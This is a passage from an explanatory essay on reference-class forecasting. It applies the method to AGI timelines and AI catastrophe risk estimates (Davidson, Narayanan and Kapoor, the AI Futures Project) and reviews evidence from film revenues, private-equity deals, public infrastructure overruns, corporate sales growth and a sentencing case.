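The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. The forecast therefore depends mainly on N, which Davidson chose by looking at reference classes. The table gives his figures for four classes and the chance of AGI by 2036 that each implies under the formula.

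| Reference class | First-trial probability | Implied chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2% or 12% | Most |
| Important technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
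| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. The list is biased because it leaves out fields that failed. To allow for this, his conservative estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

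The second class is a check on the method. If ten fields are each trying to build a transformative technology, and the same reasoning gives all ten a good chance, it will predict too many revolutions in the next decade. For the third class, Davidson assumed that two developments in history had been transformative enough to count, and argued that AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. The figure for conjectures came from the research group AI Impacts, which found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

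Davidson had the best data on conjectures, but he considered that class least like AGI because he doubted that proving a conjecture resembles building a general intelligence. The class he thought most relevant had only 11 successes. Kahneman and Tversky's editor faced a similar trade-off between relevance and amount of data when choosing between the author's few earlier books and the many hard-cover novels. Davidson weighed the classes by how relevant they seemed, without a formula, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. This range gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of between 1.5% and 9%. He wrote that all the arguments were fairly weak and that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

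He then varied what counts as an attempt. If progress depends on the number of researchers or the amount of computing power, and both are growing fast, the years from 2021 to 2036 contain far more attempts than 16 ordinary years would. His central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he counted increases in researcher-years, and to 15% when he counted increases in computing power. For his overall forecast, he started with a weight of 30% on each of the three versions and 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built. This gave about 8% by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

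Choosing the starting date also requires a judgment of similarity, because the date determines which failures count. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, the chance by 2036 falls from 8.9% to 0.22%, given a first-trial probability of 1/100. Davidson objected that this treats a year in the ancient world, when technology hardly changed, as equal to a modern one. When he weighted each year by its economic growth, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as 220 attempts, and the chance came to 4.0%. Similarity-based forecasting applies the same idea to past projects.

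These figures are from 2021, and Davidson offered them as a starting point that people should revise in light of other evidence. If 2026 ends without AGI, the simplest version of the formula, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, gives a chance of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years to 2036. The chance has fallen because there have been six more failures and fewer years remain. But the person in isolation doesn't know what AI systems have learned to do in those six years. Davidson named this as a weakness of his method, and said it made his near-term figures too high because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The same omission now makes them look too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress over the previous 18 months had been faster than most forecasters expected.

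### Is there a class for human extinction?

Estimates from reference classes vary even more on whether AI will be catastrophic. Freitas Groff (2023) surveyed several classes and found that they put the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines them. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. Freitas Groff concluded that concern about AI does not depend on speculation or on a tiny chance of disaster, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above one half.

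Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not use probabilities of AI existential risk at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecast from past cases is reliable only to the extent that the process that produced those cases resembles the one that will produce the new case. The two processes are practically the same for coin tosses, and similar enough for car accidents that insurers make money. Political upheavals are harder to forecast, though a forecaster can still find some earlier ones to count.

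People have proposed animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents as reference classes for human extinction from AI. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these past events bears on either. Forecasters then choose a class by intuition, and the resulting number looks more scientific than it is. In their subtitle, Narayanan and Kapoor call this speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

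The width of Freitas Groff's range supports their argument, because a government would act very differently on 1 in 10,000 and on 1 in 6. But the argument applies equally to low estimates. If no past case shows that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, none shows that it is unlikely either, and a government that decides to do nothing is also acting on some view of the risk. Defenders of such forecasts add that a stated probability at least lets people see where they disagree. Forecasters have continued to make these estimates. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people.

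### Electricity and the internet

The same two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), later proposed their own comparison. *AI as Normal Technology* groups AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their transformative effects. The opposing view, as they describe it, treats AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

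These technologies are alike in going through a series of stages between invention and effects, each at its own pace. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan's example of an invention was large language models, and his example of a product built on one was an AI code editor. Diffusion comes next, as individuals start by making simple apps for themselves and people later adapt more thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption runs decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly.

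As a forecast of adoption, this comparison does fairly well on the test they set in 2024, because there are past cases to count and a reason to think that a similar process is at work. Slow adoption has happened many times, whereas no technology has ever wiped out humanity. The hospitals and courts that have to decide what to do with AI are also the same sort of organizations that once had to decide what to do with computers, and they still have budgets, liability and staff with settled habits.

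The comparison gives much weaker support to the forecast that AI will remain a tool. Electricity and the internet never became autonomous agents, but nobody had any reason to think they could, so their history is about as little evidence on that question as animal extinctions are. Narayanan and Kapoor need an inside-view argument for this part of their prediction, about how AI works or how people will control it. The possibility that AI could act autonomously also affects the forecast of adoption. People took decades to redesign factories around electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI might do some of the adapting itself.

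Critics have concentrated on this gap. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "impacts arrive gradually" to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, and even that the policies the two recommend may be right, but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. The objection is sound. On Hanson's figures, human hunters needed 230,000 years to double their numbers, and that slow growth didn't make them a normal animal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called its July 2025 post "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology".

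Adoption seems to have been fast in software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". A forecast of slow adoption in hospitals and courts could still be right, because a bad decision there is harder to undo than a bad line of code. This suggests that "AI adoption" may be too broad a category to have one speed.

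### Trends within AI

The AI Futures Project mostly doesn't use past technologies as a reference class. In its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. But the comparison only conveys the size of the change. They based the scenario on extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback and experience inside an AI company.

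The latest forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) is a clearer case. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. An estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, influenced them most. METR put progress at the AI company Anthropic at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

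They then extended three trends. The recent rise in AI's "research taste", extended along a straight line, gave July or September 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027. Their own model of AI progress gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 estimate. They also cited a toy model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can rapidly improve itself through software alone. Davidson is also credited with the forecast that leaves out recent AI progress.

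These methods use measurements of AI, and of the companies that build it, at successive dates, rather than the outcomes of earlier technologies. These cases are much closer to the one being forecast than farming or electricity is, because they come from AI's own past. But a trend is useful only if next year resembles past years in whatever keeps the trend going, and the forecaster still has to choose which past years to use.

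The group's revisions show how much this can matter. Much of its earlier work used METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. Both forecasters had used 5.5 months, and they moved to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because newer models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace human programmers, from three years of work to one.

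By a rough calculation, the choice of years moves the date by more than a year. The horizon at 80% success was about 3.1 hours in May 2026, so reaching a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would take a little over nine doublings. That is about 37 months at the faster rate and 51 months at the slower one. Requiring a three-year horizon would add another six to nine months. The doubling time also may not stay constant. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed among the method's "huge weaknesses" that people disagree about whether the trend bends upward, and that it is doubtful any particular horizon corresponds to replacing programmers. They had come to prefer extrapolating the speed-up that AI gives software engineers.

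Less than three months after that August update, METR's estimate surprised the group. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The trends of early 2026 had been a poor guide to the autumn. Lifland and colleagues responded by giving more weight to the recent, faster pace, which is reasonable if AI's contribution to research has changed how progress happens. But that change would also make earlier data less relevant, leaving fewer months on which to base the forecast. When they required their model to match both the November figure and a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, it predicted slower progress than when they used the November figure alone.

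Trends may also stop holding when what drives them changes. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people forecast AI's capabilities well by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, but that the same methods fail for politics, the economy and culture, which increasingly determine what happens with AI. Lifland and colleagues set aside one such break, a deliberate slowdown. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, other forecasters also changed their dates in response to METR's estimate, although many skeptics remain.

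### A panel that uses both

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses past technologies as well as trends. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

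The panelists used electricity differently than *AI as Normal Technology* does. They used it to indicate how large an effect they expected AI to have, so they could think AI as important as electricity without expecting it to spread as slowly. Their percentages don't come from counting how many past inventions reached level 8. A panelist still has to make a judgment of similarity, but only about what an equally large effect would look like.

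Panelists in the same survey also forecast a trend, METR's 80% time horizon. They were told it stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted it would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. An AI model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Lifland and colleagues give a date of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since doing one job is easier than doing all of them, and part may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's estimate.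 But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so the two groups also disagree about whether the recent pace of AI research or the slower history of technology is the better guide.

The table sets the main choices side by side.

| Past cases | Shared feature | Forecast | Main dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw: beliefs in the coming of a new world | Somebody expects a radically different world | Such beliefs never come true (alleged) | The grounds for the belief, from visions to working machines |
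| Hanson: brains, hunters, farming, industry | Something starts doubling far faster than before | Next doubling time of one to two weeks | Brain size, population and the economy are different quantities |
| Yudkowsky: the origin of life, human design | A new kind of process does the designing | Expecting business as usual will prove far too conservative | Nobody set out to bring about the origin of life |
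| Davidson: ambitious technologies, transformative technologies, conjectures | People work for years on a hard goal | 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% (made in 2021) | Unfinished versions of most past inventions could not help with the research |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: electricity, the internet | A general-purpose technology that organizations must adapt to | Adoption decades behind capability in high-stakes fields | Earlier technologies could not act or adapt themselves |
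| Lifland and colleagues: recent years of AI progress | The same field, measured in the same ways | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | AI now does part of the work that drives the trend |

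## Do many similar cases predict better than one or a few?

It is too early to score most forecasts about AI. Films, business deals and railways produce results within a few years, and researchers have used them to test whether forecasters do better with many similar cases than with one or two, or with none. Most of the evidence favors using many, but nearly all of it comes from cases with close precedents.

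### What extra cases can add

There is a statistical reason to expect more cases to help. Suppose a studio wants to forecast a film's revenue, and the revenues of films of that kind have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $40 million. If the studio picks one earlier film at random and uses its revenue as the forecast, the forecast can fail in two ways. The new film may be far from the average, and so may the old one. Averaging several old films reduces the second risk but not the first. If σ is the standard deviation, n is the number of past films and b is the gap between the true average for those films and the true average for films like the new one, the expected squared error is

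σ²(1 + 1/n) + b²

The table gives the square root of this, a typical error, for films of the right kind (b = 0) and for films of a kind whose average earnings are $40 million higher or lower.

| Past films averaged | Typical error, right kind of film | Typical error, average off by $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $57 million | $69 million |
| 2 | $49 million | $63 million |
| 5 | $44 million | $59 million |
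| 40 | $40 million | $57 million |

Most of the gain comes from the first few films. Forty films of the wrong kind predict about as badly as one of the right kind, so a large class predicts better than a single good precedent only if b is smaller than about one standard deviation.

The gain is clearest for events that either happen or don't. If 40% of curriculum teams fail, as Fox recalled, a forecaster who copies the outcome of one random team will be wrong 48% of the time. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.48, compared with 0.24 for someone who always forecasts 40% and 0.25 for someone who knows nothing and always forecasts 50%.

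But people who argue from a precedent look for the closest case they know rather than picking one at random, and its similarity might make up for having only one case.

### Private-equity deals

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this on decisions in private equity, where firms buy stakes in companies hoping to sell them at a profit. They found that forming a reference class worked better than using a few analogies familiar to the decision maker.

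McKinsey Quarterly describes what appears to be the same experiment, with a group at one private-equity company. The group first forecast the return on an investment it already held by tracing the investment from beginning to end and listing the steps and milestones needed to reach its targets. The median forecast was a return of about 50%. The group then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones, including each category's average return and how good the group's own investment was by comparison. The group's initial forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

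*Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, a Simple Model blog post based on David Epstein's book *Range*, reports a smaller gap. According to the post, the investors expected their own deals to return 50% more than very similar outside deals, and they sharply lowered their forecasts when someone pointed this out. The post also reports that Lovallo had expected the opposite, because he thought the investors would be better at forecasting the deals they had researched exhaustively.

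Neither account reports what the investments earned, so the gap shows only that the investors' beliefs were inconsistent, because they expected an unusual return from a deal they considered roughly typical. It doesn't show which belief was wrong, although what we know about planners makes optimism the more likely explanation.

People judged similarity both when they listed many deals and when they recalled a few, so avoiding that judgment can't explain the advantage of the class. The number of deals may not fully explain it either. The few analogies came from deals the decision maker already knew, and investors may remember their triumphs better than their ordinary deals. Asking for a whole class makes them look past the cases that come to mind first.

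### Nineteen films

In their second study, Lovallo and colleagues found that similarity-based forecasting predicted film revenues better than regression models, which use variables such as a film's budget.

Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, describe revenue forecasts for 19 films in wide release that were based on similar earlier films. Moviegoers with no special expertise read a brief summary of each film's plot, stars and other notable features, and rated its similarity to earlier films in online surveys. Each forecast was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by these ratings. On average, the forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression. They were especially good at identifying films that would earn little, which is useful because only three or four films in ten break even or make a profit.

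Lovallo gives more detail in a McKinsey podcast interview, *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers compared each film with 40 others, chosen by genre, actors and story line, and the raters needed only a poster and a line or two of description. He puts the average error at 25%, but that is for a model that combined the similarity ratings with the usual regression variables, not for the weighted average alone. The head of a studio told him that the studio's own forecasts were off by 100% on average, and gave the example of a film that is expected to make $100 million but makes $50 million or $150 million. Either miss is only 50% of the forecast, so the studio's average error may have been lower than 100%.

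The studio head also said the studio sometimes based a forecast on one analogy, and never on more than two. Lovallo offered to forecast the next slate of films and charge nothing if it didn't help. The studio head refused, saying he would be in the job for only a few years and didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

Judgments of similarity entered the film forecasts twice, when the researchers picked the class and when the moviegoers set the weights. Goodman had warned that "similar" means little until someone says in what respect, but the moviegoers seem to have managed without being told. A likely reason is that they were also the customers, and people who find two films alike may well go to see both. Their sense of similarity was therefore causally connected to the outcome, which it wouldn't be if they were rating bridges to forecast construction costs.

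The film result doesn't show how much the weights themselves added. Courtney and colleagues compare the weighted average with experts and regression, but give no figure for a plain average of the same films. There is a little evidence on this from construction. In November 2025, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers on the method. One of them, by Zani, Adey and Carroll, found in a simulated application that a weighted class forecast cost deviations more accurately than an ordinary one, but the reviewers warn that few people have tested the technique. (How to choose the class in the first place is a separate question, which *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) takes up for company sales.)

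### Britain's experiment with public works

Governments have used reference classes on a much larger scale. Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into public planning, collected data on how far the costs of past projects had exceeded their estimates. Planners can use such data to choose a percentage, called an uplift, to add to the estimate for a new project. Cantarelli and colleagues cite his figures for railways, where an uplift of 40% gives an even chance of staying within budget and an uplift of 68% cuts the risk of an overrun to 10%.

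In 2003, Britain became the first country to require the method for major public projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 large transport projects approved after that date and finished before 2019, of which 39 were British and 68 American. The American planners used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a range of total costs by repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain costs. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and American planners aimed for 70%.

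| | Britain before 2003 | Britain after 2003 | United States after 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 38% | 5% | 8% |
| Intended share within budget | | 50% | 70% |
| Actual share within budget | | 62% | 53% |

Park concludes that the method worked as intended. The fall from 38% to 5% is impressive, but the first figure comes from a review of 50 large public procurement projects over the previous 20 years, and the second from Park's 39 transport projects. Anything else that changed in British planning after 2003 could also have contributed to the fall.

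The American projects help to rule out improvements that both countries shared, such as better construction techniques. To make the budgets comparable, Park recalculated the British ones as if planners had also aimed for a 70% chance of staying within them. British projects then finished 4.7% under budget on average and American ones 7.7% over, a difference of about 12 percentage points, far less than the 33 in the before-and-after comparison. The difference was statistically significant across all projects (p = 0.03), but not quite for roads alone (p = 0.09), which made up most of the sample. Park also has no American figures from before 2003, which would show whether the gap opened only when Britain changed its method, and relies instead on earlier research that found no significant difference between projects in the two countries.

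An uplift also reduces overruns because they are measured against a larger budget. If planners first estimate a project at £100 million and it costs £138 million, it has overrun by 38%. If they raise the budget to £131 million and it still costs £138 million, the overrun is only 5%. The method is meant to produce realistic budgets, and a realistic budget may lead a government to reject a project it would otherwise have approved. But the average overrun can fall without anyone getting better at predicting which projects will go wrong. After 2003, individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Larger budgets may even raise costs because, as Park notes, money set aside for contingencies is more likely to be spent.

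The figures also leave out many of the worst projects, because Park counted only completed ones, and they exclude cost increases from before the design was finished, when much of the growth in costs happens.

Park's results also bear on a disagreement between Flyvbjerg and Kahneman. Flyvbjerg thought the method would do little where planners understate costs on purpose to win approval. Kahneman thought it would help there too, as long as an independent agency did the check, because the forecast comes from past results, so the planners' motives don't affect it. Park sides with Kahneman. Among privately financed projects, whose investors had less reason to understate costs, the average overrun rose from 1% to 9%. That fits the idea that the method works largely by overriding people who want a low number, but Park's sample had only eight such projects, and one or two bad ones could account for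 the rise.

### A Danish megaproject and the wider record

Themsen reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, after following a Danish public megaproject worth several billion kroner. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Themsen found that reference class forecasting did not make the cost estimates more accurate. In Themsen's view, many connected people and tools influence an estimate, so it is naïve to expect a correction to work when the estimating itself is political.

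A study of one project can't show how often the method fails, or what the estimates would have been without it. It can show how people arrived at the numbers, which is invisible in Park's averages. (Themsen's project is also a single precedent. Anyone who trusts many cases over one should give Park more weight on how well the method usually works, and Themsen more on how it can go wrong.)

Most of the other studies that Cantarelli and colleagues discuss are favorable. Several calculate what a reference class would have forecast for finished projects and compare that with what the projects cost. This tests two methods on the same projects, so differences between countries or decades can't explain the result. But nobody acted on those forecasts. Park objects that retrospective tests can't show how planners behave when a forecast matters, and planners who expect an uplift might submit even lower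 estimates.

The retrospective studies do show when a reference class helps. Across 420 public buildings in Turkey, using a reference class gave better forecasts than regression before the design stage but worse ones afterward. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's formula, since the class average should count for less as planners learn more about the building. In Iceland, where road planners were already forecasting well, a study of 110 transport projects found no pressing need for the method.

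A more accurate budget doesn't guarantee better decisions. A study of 57 hydropower projects with World Bank finance found that reference class forecasting would have prevented some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the projects' overall economic performance.

Other studies in the review confirm that a class has to be similar to the new case as well as large. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes for one construction project, from construction projects in general down to the finishing of offices. The method outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam studied 52 projects and found that forecasts became more accurate when projects in the class shared more properties with the new project, but less reliable because fewer projects qualified. In the formula for films, narrowing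 the class reduces both b and n.

### Planners who think their project is unique

Cantarelli and colleagues use the term "uniqueness bias" for planners' insistence that their project is different, however much it resembles earlier ones. In 2024, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that, in a study of 219 projects, planners' sense that their project was unique was associated with worse performance.

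The natural explanation is that people who see no precedents don't learn from them, so they set budgets that earlier projects would have shown to be unrealistic and repeat earlier mistakes. But the correlation has other possible explanations. Some projects really are unusual, and those may also be harder to manage. People may also come to see a project as exceptional once it has begun to go wrong, because that is more comfortable than blaming bad management.

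Even if the natural explanation is correct, it only supports consulting a reference class, not any particular one. For example, suppose a computerized signaling system for a railway has an estimated cost of $100 million. In the research that Cantarelli and colleagues cite, overruns average 40% for rail and 73% for information technology. The system belongs to both classes, so its planners could forecast $140 million or $173 million. The study of 219 projects gives them a reason not to stay at $100 million, but it doesn't help them choose between the other two figures.

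The planners might benefit without having to choose between the rail and technology classes. Cantarelli and colleagues also cite a list by Flyvbjerg and Gardner of 25 types of project, whose average cost overruns range from 1% to 238%. Using any of these classes would raise the planners' estimate, which is the right direction if they are too optimistic. If the signaling system ends up costing $150 million, both the rail figure and the technology figure will have been closer than the planners' own. The choice of class still matters, because planners who used the 238% figure would forecast $338 million and be much further off than if they had ignored past projects.

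McKinsey Quarterly reports that using the correct reference class can reduce errors by 70%. The studies of films and public works show that people can often find a good enough class when many are plausible and most lead to the same conclusion.

### Events without close precedents

In all these studies, the new case was one more film, deal or project, and researchers could usually check the forecast against an outcome. Cantarelli and colleagues quote Flyvbjerg's view that the outside view helps most with nonroutine projects, but he meant projects that managers in a particular place or organization have "never attempted before". A city building its first tram line, for example, can learn from the many cities that already have trams.

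Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Brown, Lux and Cowan, whose 2024 work the same review discusses, recommend using reference classes to estimate the cost of one, and say the class must consist of projects of similar novelty and complexity. That could mean early nuclear reactors, particle accelerators or space telescopes. Adding more such projects wouldn't reduce the error b, which nobody can measure until somebody has built some fusion plants.

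Courtney and colleagues recommend learning from past cases even when executives don't understand what leads to success and can't predict the range of outcomes. For example, they suggest that McDonald's look at the tobacco, gaming, firearms, carbonated drinks and baked goods industries when deciding how to respond to public concern about obesity. This may well be the best McDonald's can do, but the film study doesn't show that it would work. The moviegoers in that study were comparing films with films, and someone comparing hamburgers with firearms has no such familiar basis for the ratings.

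Similar cases are easy to collect even for momentous events. In 2004, Kalev Sepp, a former special-forces officer, listed 53 counterinsurgency conflicts that resembled the Iraq war, with the strategies and outcomes of each. According to McKinsey Quarterly, this took him little more than 36 hours. Lovallo says in the podcast that the list helped redirect the war with "temporary success", but we can't know how the war would have gone without it.

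Averaging still helps with such events. Davidson's 11 technologies together are a safer guide to how long ambitious research takes than one picked at random, because a single technology might have been unusually quick or slow. Correcting for optimism is harder than it is for public works. Planners of public works are usually too optimistic, and comparison with any of the 25 types of project would make their estimates less so. The classes proposed for AI, such as failed prophecies and Hanson's growth modes, would move an estimate in different directions, so a forecaster who stops treating AI as unique still doesn't know whether to raise or lower it.

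## Can past outcomes show which similarities matter?

A forecaster with enough past outcomes can use them to choose between similarity measures, as Gilboa and colleagues proposed, instead of arguing about which features ought to matter. This is the main reply to the claim that choosing a reference class is only a matter of opinion. The method works well for company sales, where forecasters have hundreds of thousands of outcomes, and for hospital admissions. But it depends on conditions that unprecedented events rarely meet. People who argue about which past cases resemble AI, for example, have few outcomes to check their opinions against.

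### Seventy years of company sales

In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) ran such a test on 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. They forecast each firm's sales growth over one, three, five and ten years. For each firm, they formed a class of the past firms closest to it on a single feature. The features included total assets, the price-to-earnings ratio, and the recent change in operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of sales. With 27 features, three class sizes and four lengths of history, they had 324 versions of the method for each forecasting period. They compared these with the usual practice of grouping firms by industry, and with an earlier scheme that sorts firms into eleven bands by sales. Every class used only outcomes that a forecaster could have known at the time.

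Theising and colleagues scored each version by finding, for each firm, the share of its class that had grown no faster than the firm itself went on to grow. If the classes give the right distributions, these shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. One firm in ten should land in the bottom tenth of its class, half below the median, and so on. If two firms in ten land in the bottom tenth, the classes have made bad results look too rare. They compared the actual spread with an even one at nine points. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, calculated from their totals, for the best version of each approach.

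| How the class was formed | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in operating margin | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Sales bands | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Broad industry | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Narrow industry | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 3.18 |

Grouping companies by changes in operating margin worked best over every period, while grouping them by industry worked worst at one, three and five years. Over those periods, narrow industry groups ranked 295th, 309th and 296th out of 336 versions even with the most favorable length of history, though they came near the middle at ten years. This test counts against comparing retailers only with other retailers, even though that approach is plausible.

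Theising and colleagues suggest that margins do well because they condense a lot of information, such as how strong a firm's competitors are. Past changes in margin can be calculated only for firms with several years of records, so the feature might have looked good because it left out young and unstable firms. When the researchers limited every version to the same firms, changes in margin still came first.

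### What a calibrated class leaves open

Forecasts are calibrated if outcomes occur as often as predicted. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about individual firms. Across the whole dataset, median sales growth over one year was 4.9%. Sales fell by 25% or more in about 9% of cases and rose by more than 45% in about 12%. If a forecaster gave this same distribution to every firm, the forecasts would be calibrated because the distribution is a record of those outcomes.

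Any grouping would pass if growth within each group stayed the same over time, even grouping firms by the first letter of their names. A good score therefore shows mainly that a class's past growth was a fair guide to its later growth, not that the feature separates firms that will grow from firms that won't. Industry may have scored badly because industries' growth rates change from one decade to the next, even if a firm's industry matters a great deal in any given year.

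A test based on squared error would reward forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. If half of all firms were certain to grow and the other half certain to shrink, a forecaster who gave every firm a 50% chance of growth would be calibrated, and so would one who knew which firms would grow. But the average squared gap between forecast and outcome would be 0.25 for the first forecaster and zero for the second.

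Changes in margin do seem to carry some information about individual firms. For 2018, Theising and colleagues compared the classes they would form for firms with different changes in margin over six years. Median one-year growth was about zero in the class for a firm near the bottom of the ranking and 4.7% in the class for one near the top. But growth within the classes had a standard deviation of between 12 and 29 percentage points, so two firms in the same class could easily differ by far more than the two medians did.

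In their Amazon example, Theising and colleagues chose the reference class by change in margin alone, so it included much smaller companies. The 43 analysts who made forecasts from 2018 expected sales to grow by 14% to 23% in the following year, between the 77th and 88th percentiles of the class. Theising and colleagues wrote that the analysts ought to have good reasons for such optimism. Amazon's sales then grew by about 20%. One success is little evidence about analysts in general, but these analysts evidently knew something about Amazon that its change in margin didn't show.

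### How much heroin did Charles Shonubi carry?

Courts often have to estimate a quantity for one person. Buchholz (2023) describes one such case, *United States v. Shonubi*, in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*. On December 10, 1991, officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport arrested Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips from Nigeria, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried on all eight trips.

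The trial court first treated Shonubi's last trip as the single precedent for the other seven, multiplying 427.7 grams by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms. An appeals court vacated the sentence for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate, which the appeals court also rejected, used the amounts found on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. It could instead have used the amounts found on smugglers of every nationality, or on Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, where he worked.

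The legal scholar Edward Cheng thinks statisticians already know how to handle such choices. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), he compares choosing a class to drawing a curve through points on a graph of students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A very wiggly curve will pass closer to the points, but it will predict the next group of students badly because it follows accidents of this one. Statisticians call this overfitting, and Cheng thinks a class that is too narrow overfits in the same way, because it is defined partly by attributes that made a difference only by chance.

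As Buchholz explains, Cheng proposed using measures such as the Akaike information criterion, which in its standard form is

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of quantities estimated from the data to fit the model, and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. The preferred model is the one with the lowest score. A better fit lowers the score, and each extra estimated quantity raises it by 2.

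Suppose the court has records of 100 smugglers. The defense wants one average amount for all of them, and the prosecution wants separate averages for Nigerians and for everyone else. Separate averages will almost always fit the records better, even if nationality makes no difference, because they also fit chance variation. If the amounts vary around each average in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the split scores better on the criterion only when it reduces the average squared error by more than about 2%. With 1,000 smugglers, the threshold is about 0.2%. The criterion therefore allows narrower classes as records accumulate, which makes Reichenbach's advice about "reliable statistics" more precise.

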